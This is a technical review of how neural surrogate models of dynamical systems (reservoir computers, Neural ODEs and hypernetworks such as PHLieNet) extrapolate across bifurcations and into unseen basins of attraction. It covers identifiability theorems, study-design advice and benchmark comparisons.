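Runs at a single parameter value can at best identify the vector field at that value. The equations dx/dt = px − x³ and dx/dt = −(2 + p)x − x³ are identical at p = −1, so even a recording of every transient there could not distinguish them. At p = 0.25, the first has stable states at ±0.5, while every solution of the second still decays to zero.

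Adding more parameter values does not remove the problem by itself. Suppose the training values are −1, −0.75, −0.5 and −0.25, with unlimited transients at each. Let

q(p) = (p + 1)(p + 0.75)(p + 0.5)(p + 0.25)

and subtract q(p)x from the true field. The change is invisible in training because q is zero at all four values. Between them, q never exceeds 0.004 in size, so a test at withheld values inside the range would hardly notice it either. At p = 0.25, however, q is 0.47, and the coefficient of x falls from 0.25 to −0.22. The altered system has no bifurcation at any p. A product of this kind exists for every finite set of training values. It is a polynomial, so requiring the field to be smooth does not exclude it, but requiring the field to be linear in p does.

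Many textbook models are linear in p, and Trede and colleagues study surrogates of such systems. In the Lorenz system, ρ enters only one of the nine entries of the Jacobian. A surrogate usually lets all nine vary with the parameter, and the training data may not determine the extra variation. Trede and colleagues show that the effect of this variation on the Jacobian can grow in proportion to p outside the training range, until an eigenvalue crosses the stability boundary and the surrogate has a false bifurcation. They assume that the data do not determine the extra variation. That is plausible for runs that stay near fixed points, but trajectories that covered the state space at several values of ρ would determine it.

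### What one long trajectory determines

At a fixed parameter value, what data can reveal about the dynamics depends strongly on the class of functions allowed. Shumaylov and colleagues prove that if the vector field can be any continuous function, a single trajectory can identify it only if the trajectory comes arbitrarily close to every state in the region of interest. A trajectory that settles onto a small attractor does not meet this condition.

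Analytic functions, such as polynomials and networks with tanh activations, are much more constrained. They equal their own power series around every point, and one that is zero throughout some region is zero everywhere, so local data can determine distant behaviour. Shumaylov and colleagues prove that a trajectory on a chaotic attractor determines an analytic vector field in d dimensions if the attractor's fractal dimension exceeds d − 1. The Lorenz attractor meets this condition because it has a dimension of about 2.06 in a three-dimensional space.

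A trajectory approaching an equilibrium can identify the whole vector field, even though the equilibrium alone identifies almost nothing. Shumaylov and colleagues give the example of a trajectory in the plane that spirals into the origin. It crosses every line through the origin infinitely often, at points that accumulate at the origin. If two analytic fields agree along the spiral, their difference is zero at all these points, so it must be zero on every such line. The two fields are therefore the same everywhere in the plane.

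A conserved quantity can prevent data from a single run from determining the vector field. A frictionless oscillator's energy E keeps its initial value E₀, so E − E₀ is zero throughout the run. The modeller can therefore add any multiple of E − E₀ to any component of the learned field without changing the fit to that run.

These results suggest that data from a chaotic regime carry more information about other behaviour than data from a steady one. In experiments on Lorenz-96, a simple atmospheric model, Shumaylov and colleagues found that prediction outside the training distribution became possible just as the system became chaotic. The uniqueness theorems assume exact data. For noisy data and a finite list of candidate terms, Shumaylov and colleagues bound the error by a sum of terms proportional to the noise in the states, the noise in the rates and 1/√T, where T is the length of the run.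 This bound applies to the average error over the attractor. The error elsewhere can be much larger, as it is in the pitchfork when the data stay near zero. Chaotic data from a single value of p also do not identify how the dynamics depend on p.

### Göring and colleagues on unseen basins

Göring and colleagues keep the parameter fixed and withhold part of the state space. In a multistable system, they treat each basin of attraction as a domain, train on some basins and test on the others. They call this problem out-of-domain generalisation. It resembles prediction across a bifurcation in that the surrogate has to produce an attractor absent from its training data.

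They measure failure with the two tests introduced earlier, the Wasserstein distance and the comparison of Lyapunov exponents. A starting state passes the second test if the predicted largest exponent is within 25 per cent of the true value and the predicted long-run set lies close to the true one. The error on this test is the share of starting states that fail. A problem is strictly learnable if every model in the allowed class with zero error on the training basins also has zero error on the test basins.

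Their first theorem on learnability covers vector fields that are weighted sums of known terms, such as polynomials up to a given degree. If the list includes the right terms, one trajectory from one basin determines all the weights, and therefore the dynamics in every other basin. This fails if some weighted sum of the terms, with weights not all zero, is zero along the whole trajectory. For data on the unit circle, x² + y² − 1 is such a sum. With polynomials up to third degree, its products with x and y are also such sums, so the weights in each equation can vary in three independent directions without changing the field on the circle.

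One can easily check this condition by forming the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the sum of ψᵢψⱼ over all data points, where ψ₁, …, ψₘ are the candidate terms. If the matrix sends a nonzero vector to zero, the data do not constrain the combination of terms with those coefficients. For the pitchfork with terms x and x³, the matrix is zero when all the data lie at the origin. When the data include a transient, the matrix sends only the zero vector to zero. With noisy data, an eigenvalue may be small rather than zero, and the smaller it is, the more weakly the data constrain the corresponding combination.

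The second theorem allows any continuously differentiable field and reaches the opposite conclusion. The proof starts from the true field f and picks a small region inside the unseen basin, away from its attractor. Let s be a field with a stable fixed point in that region, and let Λ be a smooth function that equals 1 in the middle of the region and 0 outside it. The field

g = f + Λ(s − f)

is identical to f throughout the training basin but has an extra attractor in the unseen one. Moving the fixed point gives infinitely many such fields. The result holds for any loss function and any amount of data from the training basin. The same construction works for a control parameter: if Λ depends on p and is zero over the training range, g can have any attractor one likes beyond it.

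The theorem shows that some wrong models fit the data perfectly, but not that training selects them, which has to be tested experimentally.

### Experiments across basins

Göring and colleagues trained a reservoir computer, a Neural ODE and a piecewise-linear recurrent network on the Duffing oscillator, dx/dt = y, dy/dt = −y/2 + x − x³/10, which describes a damped mass with two resting positions, at x ≈ ±3.16. The training data were four trajectories from the basin of one resting position, and the training was repeated 50 times for each type of model. All three types reproduced the training basin and failed on the other. The same happened in a system with two coexisting chaotic attractors, where many rollouts of the Neural ODE also diverged. When the training data came from both basins, all three types learned both attractors, so the networks were flexible enough to represent them. The recurrent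 network's error on the other basin stayed high even when it was trained on more data from the first.

They then examined why training misses the correct solution. With the small initial weights that training normally requires, every randomly initialised recurrent network they tested had a single resting state. Larger initial weights produced several attractors at the start but made the networks almost impossible to train. They also took 20 networks that had learned both basins and continued training them on only one. The error on the other basin rose about twentyfold, while the error on the training basin hardly changed. Removing the second basin's data had increased the number of directions in weight space in which the loss was flat from about 182 to 311, out of roughly 500, so the networks could drift away from the correct solution with almost no change in training loss.

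Norton, Zhang and Girvan (2025), in *Learning Beyond Experience*, obtained a different result on the same Duffing system with the same coefficients. They trained a reservoir computer on ten trajectories from one basin, and it correctly predicted the existence and location of a fixed point in the other. It assigned starting states to the right basin almost everywhere except close to the boundary, even when it received only x.

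The two experiments differed in several ways.

| | Göring and colleagues | Norton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reservoir units | 500 | 75 |
| Training trajectories | 4, each 40 time units long | 10, each 5 time units long |
| Penalty on large output weights | None | 10⁻⁸ |
| True states supplied before a rollout | 1 | 10 |
| Result in the unseen basin | Attractor missed | Attractor found if training starts were spread widely |

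The lengths of the runs matter because oscillations near a resting position shrink by a factor of e every four time units. Roughly the last half of each 40-unit run therefore lies almost exactly on the fixed point, whereas the 5-unit runs consist entirely of transient motion.

Norton and colleagues also varied the spread of starting states while keeping their method unchanged. When the starting states were drawn from a square reaching ±10 in both variables, the reservoir recovered the unseen attractor. At ±4, trajectories went instead to a spurious attractor near x = 1.11. From about ±7 upwards, training on one basin worked as well as training on both. Adding more trajectories did not make up for a narrow spread.

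The mechanics of the oscillator help explain this. A mass released from x = 10 has enough energy to swing past both resting positions before it settles into one of them. Its trajectory belongs to one basin but passes on both sides of the unseen fixed point, so the surrogate is partly interpolating. Trajectories that start close to the resting positions contain much less of this motion. Göring and colleagues tested on a region with an area of 40, smaller than the 8-by-8 square from which Norton and colleagues drew their unsuccessful training set. If Göring and colleagues started their training runs in a similar region, narrow coverage could account for much of the disagreement. No experiment has yet separated the effect of coverage from those of the penalty and the longer warm-up.

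A harder test used a pendulum above three magnets, whose basins of attraction interleave in an almost fractal pattern. A reservoir of 2,500 units, trained on 100 trajectories from one basin, predicted the right magnet in 67 per cent of trials, compared with 47 per cent for always choosing the magnet nearest to the pendulum at the start of the rollout. Only 9 of 90,000 rollouts ended at a spurious attractor far from any magnet. But in one of the unseen basins, the reservoir predicted a small limit cycle around the magnet instead of a fixed point at it.

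These successes are consistent with the second theorem. Norton and colleagues say that the data do not determine the field in the unseen basins, so some preference built into the method must do so. They suggest that the regression favours small output weights and hence simple fields, which happen to suit these systems. Explicitly restricting the functions a model can use appears to help more. *Learning unseen coexisting attractors* (2022) compared an ordinary reservoir with a "next-generation" version, which replaces the random network with a prescribed set of functions of recent measurements. On a four-dimensional system, the next-generation version predicted the properties of unseen attractors about 100 times more accurately from less training data.

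Adding transients to the training data does not always remove a false solution. Zaman, Khan and de Jong (2026), in *Reconstructing hidden attractors with reservoir computing*, studied a chaotic system that has no fixed points. Their reservoirs often reproduced its attractor well but still had fixed points. In the case they examined, adding transients moved a false fixed point but did not remove it. They removed it by changing one equation of the reservoir so that no fixed point could exist, whatever the trained weights. With this change, 47 of 420 settings matched both the Lyapunov exponent and the long-run distribution, up from 14. Zaman and colleagues tested one system and one type of reservoir, and they do not claim a general limit on what transients can do.

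### Consequences for study design

The number of training parameter values should exceed the minimum that the assumed form requires. Two values determine a straight line in p, but a third is needed to detect curvature. Spacing the values farther apart also reduces the worst-case extrapolation error. If a coefficient is linear in p and its estimate at each of two training values is off by up to δ, the extrapolated coefficient can be off by up to δ(1 + 2d/L), where L is the distance between the two values and d is the distance beyond them. For a prediction at p = 0.25, this bound is 4δ with training values of −1 and −0.5, and 24δ with −1 and −0.9.

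Including parameter values close to the suspected bifurcation also helps. In the pitchfork with a = 1, the cubic term is as large as the linear one at x = 1 when p = −1, but already at x = 0.2 when p = −0.04, so smaller disturbances are enough to measure a. The runs must be longer, though, because the state takes about 25 times as long to return to the origin.

Starting states should extend at least as far as the states expected beyond the bifurcation, and the transients should stay in the training set. Discarding them, as the PHLieNet experiments did, removes most of the information available from steady regimes. Long runs do not replace varied starting states, since their later parts mostly repeat the attractor. They can even make the model worse, because the attractor then gets most of the weight in the average loss.

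Measurement noise hides weak terms, and *Robust identifiability for symbolic recovery of differential equations* (2024) offers thresholds for deciding when the noise is too strong to judge whether an equation is unique. Random forcing of the system itself can make these terms easier to detect, because it keeps pushing the state away from rest. With forcing of strength σ = 0.1 in the pitchfork, the typical displacement is 0.07 at p = −1, where the cubic term is only half a per cent of the linear one. At p = −0.04 it is about 0.2, and the two terms are equal. Random forcing therefore matters for systems such as climate or ecosystems, where nobody can choose the starting states.

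### What has to be assumed

Better experimental design narrows the set of models that fit, but data from one side of a bifurcation never reduce it to a single model without an assumption about the form of the dynamics. *Marrying Causal Representation Learning with Dynamical Systems for Science* (2024) states that a trajectory can fully identify physical parameters if the functional form of the equation is known, but in general cannot if it is unknown. Useful assumptions include a finite list of terms, linear dependence on p and a known symmetry. Knowing a conservation law can also make the model unique in some cases where the law would otherwise prevent this.

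Tests inside the training range can refute such an assumption but cannot confirm that it holds outside it. The altered pitchfork with the extra term q(p)x would pass every test at the four training values and nearly every test between them. Ruling it out requires a measurement beyond the bifurcation or independent knowledge of how p enters the equations.

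## Theory: how the form of the model fixes its behaviour outside the training range

A surrogate's behaviour outside the training range depends on how its formula continues, because no data constrain it there. Some formulas level off, so the surrogate keeps the dynamics it had at the edge of the range. Others continue the last trend, so the surrogate may go through a real bifurcation or one that the true system does not have.

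Two one-variable systems show that a surrogate can fail either by levelling off outside the training range or by continuing the trend. Suppose the training data for dx/dt = px − x³ cover p from −1 to −0.2. A surrogate that levels off keeps the coefficient of x near −0.2 and misses the pitchfork bifurcation at p = 0, while one that extends the coefficient along a straight line predicts it. In dx/dt = −e^(−p)x, the origin is stable at every p. If training covers p from 0 to 1, the coefficient at p = 1 is −0.37 and is rising at 0.37 per unit of p. A straight line from there reaches zero at p = 2, so the surrogate that continues the trend predicts a false bifurcation, while the one that levels off correctly predicts that the origin stays stable.

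### Radial-basis embeddings saturate

PHLieNet, the hypernetwork of Vlachas and colleagues, levels off. It rescales p so that the anchors run evenly from 0 to 1, and it learns a vector eᵢ for each anchor position pᵢ. The embedding of a new p is the weighted average e(p) = Σ αᵢ(p)eᵢ, with

αᵢ(p) = exp(−(p − pᵢ)²/2σ²) / Σₖ exp(−(p − pₖ)²/2σ²),

where the bandwidth σ is 0.2. A second network turns e(p) into the weights of the forecasting network.

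The αᵢ are positive and add to 1, so e(p) stays between the anchor vectors however large p becomes. At a distance d beyond the last anchor, the ratio of the second-last weight to the last is exp(−h(2d + h)/2σ²), where h is the anchor spacing. This ratio shrinks exponentially with d. For anchors at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, it is 0.46 at p = 1, 0.13 at p = 1.2 and 0.0009 at p = 2.

The table gives the weight of the last anchor for this case and for 32 anchors, as Vlachas and colleagues used in several experiments. It also gives the average anchor position, Σ αᵢpᵢ, which shows how far the embedding has moved.

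| p | Last weight, 5 anchors | Average position, 5 anchors | Last weight, 32 anchors | Average position, 32 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.12 | 0.85 |
| 1.2 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| 2 | above 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.98 |

With 32 anchors, the last anchor's weight grows more slowly, but the neighbouring anchors also lie close to the edge, so the embedding still almost stops moving. It moves by 0.13 between p = 1 and p = 2, compared with 0.70 across the training range.

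The surrogate therefore changes a little beyond the edge and could cross a bifurcation very close to the edge. Göbel and Cheng point out that further out it becomes the fixed forecaster of the nearest anchor. Its attractors then no longer depend on p. In their tests, this helped to preserve fixed points but not to follow changing limit cycles.

This behaviour requires the division by the sum. Without it, all the Gaussian terms would decay to zero, and the surrogate would approach the forecaster that the second network produces from a zero embedding.

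### Unconstrained networks continue the trend

A ReLU unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. A network of such units is piecewise linear, so it continues in a straight line beyond its last kink. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves that when very wide two-layer networks are trained by gradient descent, their slope along any direction from the origin approaches a constant, with an error that falls in proportion to 1/distance. In the paper's experiments with networks of various depths and widths, straight lines fitted the predictions outside the data with an R² above 0.99, so the predictions become nearly linear just outside the training range.

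Networks with other activation functions extrapolate differently. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained networks with 64 hidden units on x² between −3 and 3. With ReLU units, the prediction beyond x = 3 is roughly 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6 instead of 36. With sigmoid units, which level off in both directions, the output flattened near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. With GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU, the output was nearly a straight line on each side and reached only about 1,100 at x = 200, instead of 40,000.

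A GELU network can diverge on both sides of the training range, even though a single GELU unit is flat on one side, because it usually contains some units that grow as the input increases and others that grow as it decreases. In a further test, 14 of 15 GELU networks diverged on both sides. Rocha and colleagues limit the claim of divergence to networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation layers, since other networks often drift towards a constant. A plain network that maps a single parameter p to a list of weights usually meets both conditions.

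When the output is a list of weights, continuing them linearly in p makes the dynamics change nonlinearly, because the forecasting network multiplies the weights of successive layers together. If the weights of two layers both grow in proportion to the distance d outside the training range, the Jacobian can grow as d², and with k layers as dᵏ. Its eigenvalues may therefore cross the stability boundary sooner than one would expect from the gradual trend in the weights.

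Göbel and Cheng fitted ReLU networks that map p to the weights, and they describe this map as continuing the trend of the weights. The input includes p and the sines and cosines of p at 20 frequencies. Because the sines and cosines stay bounded, the weights oscillate around a straight line far outside the training range. Closer to the range, the slower waves can bend the trend.

Extrapolating a trend gives correct predictions if the true dependence has the same shape as the trend and the data determine it. Rocha and colleagues give the example of |x|, which a ReLU network extrapolates with almost no error if the training interval includes the kink. A sawtooth with fifty teeth is also piecewise linear, but a network trained on three teeth will not produce the others.

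### Affine maps from a latent feature

The third form, θ = θ_c + lθ_v, gives each training system a latent feature l, so θ lies on a straight line by construction. *Position* (Durstewitz, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) lists three main routes to predicting unseen regimes, one of which is to extract control parameters from time series and extrapolate them.

An affine map is a natural choice when the vector field is affine in p, so that f(x, p) = f₀(x) + p f₁(x). If only the output layer of a Neural ODE varies with p, the network's vector field is linear in the varying weights. If the training states also have the same distribution at every p, the least-squares weights for such a field are exactly affine in p.

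Trede and colleagues analyse systems of this type. If p enters only as p², substituting q = p² gives the same form, but if both p and p² appear, the model needs a feature for each. Their basic models are a recurrent network, z(next) = Wψ(z) + h, and a Neural ODE, dz/dt = Wψ(z) + h, where z is the model's state and ψ its activation function. The matrix W = W_c + lW_v and the bias h = h_c + lh_v are affine in l. The Jacobian, (W_c + lW_v) diag(ψ′(z)), is also affine in l at a fixed z. Trede and colleagues identify three ways such a model can fail outside the training range.

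### Dense coupling can move or create bifurcations

With dense coupling, the model lets entries of the Jacobian vary with l even though they should not depend on p. Let the true Jacobian be J₀ + pJ₁, and let S be the surplus in the model's parameter-dependent part. In the best case, which Trede and colleagues consider, l = αp and everything except S is right, so the error in the Jacobian is αpS.

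They use the Bauer–Fike theorem to turn this into a statement about stability. If the true Jacobian is diagonalisable with eigenvector matrix V, every eigenvalue of the model lies within

κ(V) |αp| ‖S‖

of a true one, where κ(V) = ‖V‖‖V⁻¹‖. This is an upper limit on the error, so it allows false bifurcations but does not prove that they occur. V can also change with p, so the limit grows in proportion to p only if κ(V) stays bounded. The argument also assumes that the training data leave S undetermined.

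The Lorenz system shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a surrogate is exact except that it replaces β = 8/3 with β = 8/3 + s(ρ − 13.75), where 13.75 is the middle of the training range that Trede and colleagues used. With s = 0.02, β is wrong by at most 0.175, or 7 per cent, within that range. The Hopf bifurcation moves from ρ = 24.74 to 26.15, and with s = −0.02 it moves to 23.68. With s = 0.08, β is wrong by up to 26 per cent in the training range, and the Hopf bifurcation disappears, so the two fixed points stay stable at every higher ρ.

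The proposed remedy adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of θ_v, which pushes most of its entries towards zero. It leaves θ_c unpenalised because θ_c does not interact with l. Trede and colleagues also write θ_v as a product of two smaller matrices to limit its rank. In their notation θ_v has one row per feature, so with a single feature its rank is at most one even without this factorisation. Unless they factorise each layer's weight matrix separately, the penalty on absolute values must provide most of the regularisation.

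Sparsity also depends on the choice of coordinates. Their Lorenz model has 12 internal variables, connected to x, y and z by a linear map. A matrix with one non-zero entry in one set of coordinates can have many in another, but its rank does not change. Limiting the rank of each layer's dependence on l would therefore match the physics more closely than making the weights sparse.

### One feature ties position to stability

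In the second failure, the model cannot move a fixed point and change its stability independently. The fixed point z* of the Neural ODE satisfies

(W_c + lW_v)ψ(z*) + h_c + lh_v = 0.

With ReLU-like units and a large state, ψ(z*) is approximately Pz* for a constant matrix P, so

z* ≈ −(W_cP + lW_vP)⁻¹(h_c + lh_v).

For large l, the factor l cancels and z* approaches the constant −(W_vP)⁻¹h_v. Trede and colleagues show that with a bounded activation such as tanh, z* can grow at most like the logarithm of l. But for the model to get the stability right, l has to grow as fast as the true Jacobian. So if the true fixed point moves as a power of p, the model eventually fails to follow it.

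For example, the pitchfork dx/dt = px − x³ has a stable point at √p for positive p, where the Jacobian is −2p. A linear model around this point, dz/dt = −2pz + a + bp, has the right Jacobian by construction. Its fixed point is b/2 + a/(2p), which becomes 7/3 − 4/(3p) when a and b are chosen to match the true positions at p = 1 and p = 4. At p = 16 the fixed point is at 2.25 instead of 4, and it stays below 7/3 however large p gets. Even inside the fitted range, at p = 2.25, it is at 1.74 instead of 1.5. A network with more units would fit the range better but would have the same limitation far outside it.

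The theorem requires the inverse of the Jacobian to shrink like 1/l, so W_v must act on every direction of the state space. Lorenz-type coupling does not meet this condition. At the origin, the x and y part of the Lorenz Jacobian has rows (−10, 10) and (ρ, −1), and one entry of its inverse is ρ/(10(ρ − 1)), which tends to 0.1 instead of zero as ρ grows. A model with such sparse coupling can move its fixed point without limit. The theorem therefore applies to dense coupling but not to the sparse coupling that the first remedy aims at.

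Trede and colleagues also argue that the failure begins immediately outside the training range. Even if the model matches the position and its first derivative at the edge, some higher derivative differs, so the position error grows as (Δp)² or a higher power of the distance Δp from the edge. They conclude that any finite extrapolation must fail. This is too strong, because a small position error does not change the regime as long as no eigenvalue crosses the stability boundary. Their argument shows that there is some error at every distance and eventually a large one, but not how far a surrogate can extrapolate before it predicts the wrong regime.

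Their remedy, feature splitting, uses a positional feature to control only the outermost bias, which shifts the vector field without affecting its derivatives, and a dynamical feature to control all the other weights. In the pitchfork example, the bias can then grow as 2p^1.5, which puts the fixed point at √p while the Jacobian remains −2p.

A model with two ordinary features would also have enough freedom to fit the training range. But each feature would act on all the weights and add its own surplus term to the Jacobian, and these terms can grow outside the range, as before.

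### The missing p² term in discrete time

The third failure concerns recurrent networks and other models that jump from one sampling time to the next. Even if the vector field is affine in p, the flow map is not. For a constant Jacobian J, a small disturbance is multiplied over a time step Δt by

exp(JΔt) = I + JΔt + ½J²Δt² + …

If J = J₀ + pJ₁, then ½J²Δt² contains the term ½p²J₁²Δt². A model whose Jacobian is affine in l cannot reproduce this term if l is proportional to p.

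For the single equation dx/dt = px, each time step of Δt = 0.5 multiplies a disturbance by 0.607 at p = −1 and by 0.779 at p = −0.5. A straight line through these two values reaches 1, where stability is lost, at p = 0.14, while the true threshold is p = 0. With Δt = 0.1, the line reaches 1 at p = 0.026.

A curved relation between l and p would remove this error in one variable, but with several variables, one feature generally cannot follow all the curves at once. For example, if two independent variables grow at rates p and 2p, the model has to match both exp(pΔt) and exp(2pΔt) with a single l. Trede and colleagues prove that a curved relation helps only to the extent that J₁² is aligned, in the space of matrices, with the term linear in p.

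Trained models show some evidence of such curvature. In *Learning Interpretable Hierarchical Dynamical Systems Models from Time Series Data*, Brenner, Weber and colleagues (2024) found that additional principal components of the learned structure reflected higher powers of the control parameter.

The size of the missing term depends strongly on the system, and the term is zero in both systems on which Trede and colleagues test their remedies. In the Lorenz system, J₁ has only one nonzero entry, which is off the diagonal, so J₁² = 0 and the first p² term appears only at order Δt³. In the Selkov oscillator, p is a constant inflow that does not enter the Jacobian, so J₁ = 0. The theorem's assumption that the Jacobian is linear in l also does not hold for the recurrent networks they trained, because these have a hidden layer with l-dependent weights on both sides, which gives the Jacobian an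 l² term.

### The reliable extrapolation range

From this analysis Trede and colleagues derive a formula for how far a discrete-time model can be trusted. If the learned Jacobian is Ĵ₀ + lĴ₁, they define

R(l) = ½(Ĵ₀ − I + lĴ₁)²

and call a feature value reliable if ‖R(l)‖ is at most a chosen tolerance ε.

For a scalar model with Ĵ₀ − 1 = −0.02, Ĵ₁ = 0.01 and ε = 0.005, the condition is ½(−0.02 + 0.01l)² ≤ 0.005. It holds when −0.02 + 0.01l lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so the feature l must lie between −8 and 12. At l = 12 the model multiplies disturbances by 1.100 per step, while the exact exponential gives 1.105, an error of about 0.005.

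The formula does not include the training range, so its reliable interval is centred on l = 2, where disturbances neither grow nor shrink, wherever the data lie. The formula also uses the whole square of the Jacobian, although an affine model can absorb the constant and linear parts of that square. The remaining quadratic part, ½(0.01l)², would alone give an interval from l = −10 to l = 10.

At the origin of the Lorenz system with Δt = 0.01, ‖R‖ is about 0.010 at ρ = 5 and 0.028 at ρ = 28, although the p² term it is meant to measure is zero at that order. A tolerance of 0.005 would therefore reject all the training values, and users of the formula would have to choose a separate tolerance for each system.

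A fixed tolerance also does not guarantee the right regime. At l = 1.9 the scalar model multiplies disturbances by 0.999 per step, so it is only 0.001 away from instability, and an error well within the tolerance could reverse its stability. The formula also leaves out errors from surplus coupling, the link between position and stability, ordinary fitting, and the curve that converts p into l. Trede and colleagues do not test the formula's predictions in their experiments.

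### Tests on the Lorenz and Selkov systems

To run a model at a new p, Trede and colleagues fit each feature separately with a power law, a power law that can change sign, or a parabola, with power-law exponents between 0.5 and 1.5. They choose among the three curves by holding out 20 per cent of the training systems in each of five splits. This method again extrapolates a trend, now chosen from a short list, and a curve that fits well inside the training range can still be wrong outside it.

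They trained ten models for each design and plotted the median and interquartile range of the Wasserstein distance between the true and predicted bifurcation diagrams, but gave no table of values.

In the Lorenz test, the models trained on ten runs of 50 time units at each of 16 values of ρ up to 22.5 and were then tested at 30 values beyond that range. Neural ODEs with and without sparse, low-rank coupling were about equally accurate within the training range. Those without it failed at the transition to chaos, but those with it reproduced the true dynamics far beyond the training range. The recurrent networks behaved similarly. At ρ = 29, the unconstrained network settled on a fixed point, as the surrogate with s = 0.08 would, while the regularised network reproduced the chaotic attractor.

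The models could learn from transient chaos even though they were trained in the fixed-point regime. Eight of the 16 training values of ρ are above 13.93, where trajectories can wander chaotically before they settle, and the starting states covered a large box around the attractors. The models still had to predict a change of regime, in which the chaos becomes permanent, but this is a smaller step than producing chaos from data on fixed points alone.

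The Selkov oscillator, a model of sugar breakdown in cells, has the equations

dx/dt = −x + ay + x²y, dy/dt = b − ay − x²y.

With a = 0.1, the trace of its Jacobian at the fixed point changes sign at b ≈ 0.42 and b ≈ 0.79. The system oscillates for values of b between these two Hopf bifurcations. Trede and colleagues trained on 15 values of b from 0.8 to 1.1 and tested on values down to 0.3. They used short runs of 5 time units so that the data consisted mainly of transients.

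Models with feature splitting had clearly lower errors outside the training range than models with one or two ordinary features. They predicted both the start of the oscillation and its end at the lower Hopf bifurcation. The first prediction requires little extrapolation, since training stops only 0.01 above the critical value. The second is more impressive because the lower bifurcation lies 0.38 below the edge of a training range only 0.3 wide. However, Trede and colleagues show bifurcation diagrams from the best of the ten runs for each design, so the diagrams don't show how often a single trained model predicts both transitions correctly.

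Combining feature splitting with sparse coupling had different benefits in the two systems. In the Selkov system, feature splitting accounted for most of the improvement, and sparse coupling added no consistent gain. In the Lorenz system, splitting alone did not stop the models from diverging, and the combination gave the lowest error. This difference is consistent with the equations. The Selkov parameter b is a constant inflow, which the outermost bias can represent exactly, whereas the Lorenz parameter ρ multiplies x and has to act through a single entry of the Jacobian.

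The Selkov result is better evidence for splitting than for the theorem behind it. The theorem concerns the limit of very large p, but here b only falls from 0.8 to 0.3. Splitting more likely helps because it gives the model a direct way to represent a constant inflow, a solution that is harder to find when a single feature acts on all the weights.

### Models that take the parameter as an input

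The theorems apply to weights that are affine in a feature. They are also relevant to ReLU hypernetworks far outside the training range, because the weights they generate eventually become affine in p. They do not apply to PHLieNet, whose weights stop changing.

State augmentation treats p as an ordinary input, which adds a multiple of p to the bias of each first-layer unit and leaves all other weights unchanged. Formally, this is an affine model in which only those biases vary. But the stability arguments of Trede and colleagues rely on a Jacobian that grows with p, and here it cannot grow without limit. For a network with two weight matrices W₁ and W₂ and activation slopes of at most 1, the norm of the Jacobian is at most ‖W₁‖‖W₂‖ for every p. Surplus coupling can still cause errors, but they are bounded too. The missing p² term is not a general obstacle either, because p acts through nonlinear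 activations.

State augmentation has a different weakness, which the product px illustrates. Since px = ((x + p)² − (x − p)²)/4, a ReLU network can learn it by approximating two squares. If training covers x and p from −1 to 1, the network fits each square for arguments between −2 and 2 and continues it in a straight line beyond. For p ≥ 2 + |x|, the two lines give exactly 2x, so the growth rate of a small disturbance near x = 0 stays at 2, even at p = 5 or p = 50.

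With tanh units, the growth rate does not even stay at that level. A large p pushes every unit that takes p as a direct input towards +1 or −1, where the slope of tanh is almost zero, so the unit barely responds to the state. The same happens in a reservoir computer if the parameter term inside the tanh becomes much larger than the other terms. Scaling p down means that this happens only at larger values of p.

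Xu and colleagues prove that a wide ReLU network extrapolates a linear function correctly if the training inputs extend in every direction from the origin. In their experiments, networks extrapolated much worse when one input was constant in training, as p is for a surrogate trained at a single parameter value. Data taken only from fixed points also fail the condition when the combined input (x, p) has more than two components, because the points (x*(p), p) form only a few curves in that space.

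## Benchmark experiments: networks that generate weights from the parameter

Two groups have measured how much accuracy hypernetworks lose just outside their training range. Vlachas and colleagues compared PHLieNet with simpler surrogates on several small systems. Göbel and Cheng later retrained PHLieNet and compared it with JEPAWG, a hypernetwork whose generated weights continue their trend outside the training range instead of levelling off.

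### PHLieNet's design and training

PHLieNet's embedding of p has 16 to 64 numbers, and most systems use 16 to 32 anchors. The hypernetwork, which turns the embedding into the forecaster's weights, has two hidden layers of 64 units. The forecaster is a convolutional network that reads the last 64 states (32 for the Lorenz system) and outputs a rate of change. PHLieNet multiplies this rate by the sampling interval, adds the result to the current state, and repeats. Training adjusts only the anchor vectors and the hypernetwork, because the forecaster has no weights of its own.

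The standard protocol uses 50 training values of p, spread more evenly over the range than random draws. Vlachas and colleagues trained every model five times and kept the run with the lowest validation error. The validation runs use the training values of p with new starting states, so selecting on validation error does not favour models that extrapolate well. Their formal definition of interpolation also reuses the training values, but for some systems, such as Chua's circuit, they drew new values of p inside the range.

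The main baseline is an LSTM, a recurrent network with a trained memory, that takes p as an extra input. The two models also differ in forecaster type and number of trained weights, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of how p enters. Going by the published layer sizes, PHLieNet trains about half a million weights for the Lorenz system to generate a forecaster with fewer than 8,000, while the LSTM has about 10,000.

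Göbel and Cheng ran a closer control, in which the same kind of convolutional forecaster takes p as an extra input. Inside the training range, the control's time-to-threshold on the Lorenz system was 20.6, about the same as their retrained PHLieNet's (20.2). PHLieNet did better on the Rössler system (50 against 42) and the Brusselator (27 against 17), but worse on the Hénon map (650 iterations against 856). Generating the weights therefore helped on two of the four systems, although the control was trained only once.

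### Accuracy inside and outside the range

The table gives the mean time-to-threshold in time units, with a threshold of 0.2. For Chua's circuit, it gives the range over three versions of PHLieNet.

| System | PHLieNet, inside | LSTM with p, inside | PHLieNet, outside | LSTM with p, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol | 22.0 | 10.5 | 4.61 | 1.78 |
| Rössler | 60.2 | 50.5 | 29.3 | 36.1 |
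| Finance | 45.0 | 42.1 | 30.5 | 25.9 |
| Chua | 10.8–11.1 | 10.9 | 3.3–4.1 | 7.5 |

The Van der Pol oscillator, d²x/dt² = μ(1 − x²)dx/dt − x, has one stable limit cycle for every positive μ, so no bifurcation separates the training values from the test values. Yet outside the training range, time-to-threshold falls by 79 per cent for PHLieNet and 83 per cent for the LSTM. These are the largest drops in the table, so a large drop does not show that the surrogate has missed a bifurcation.

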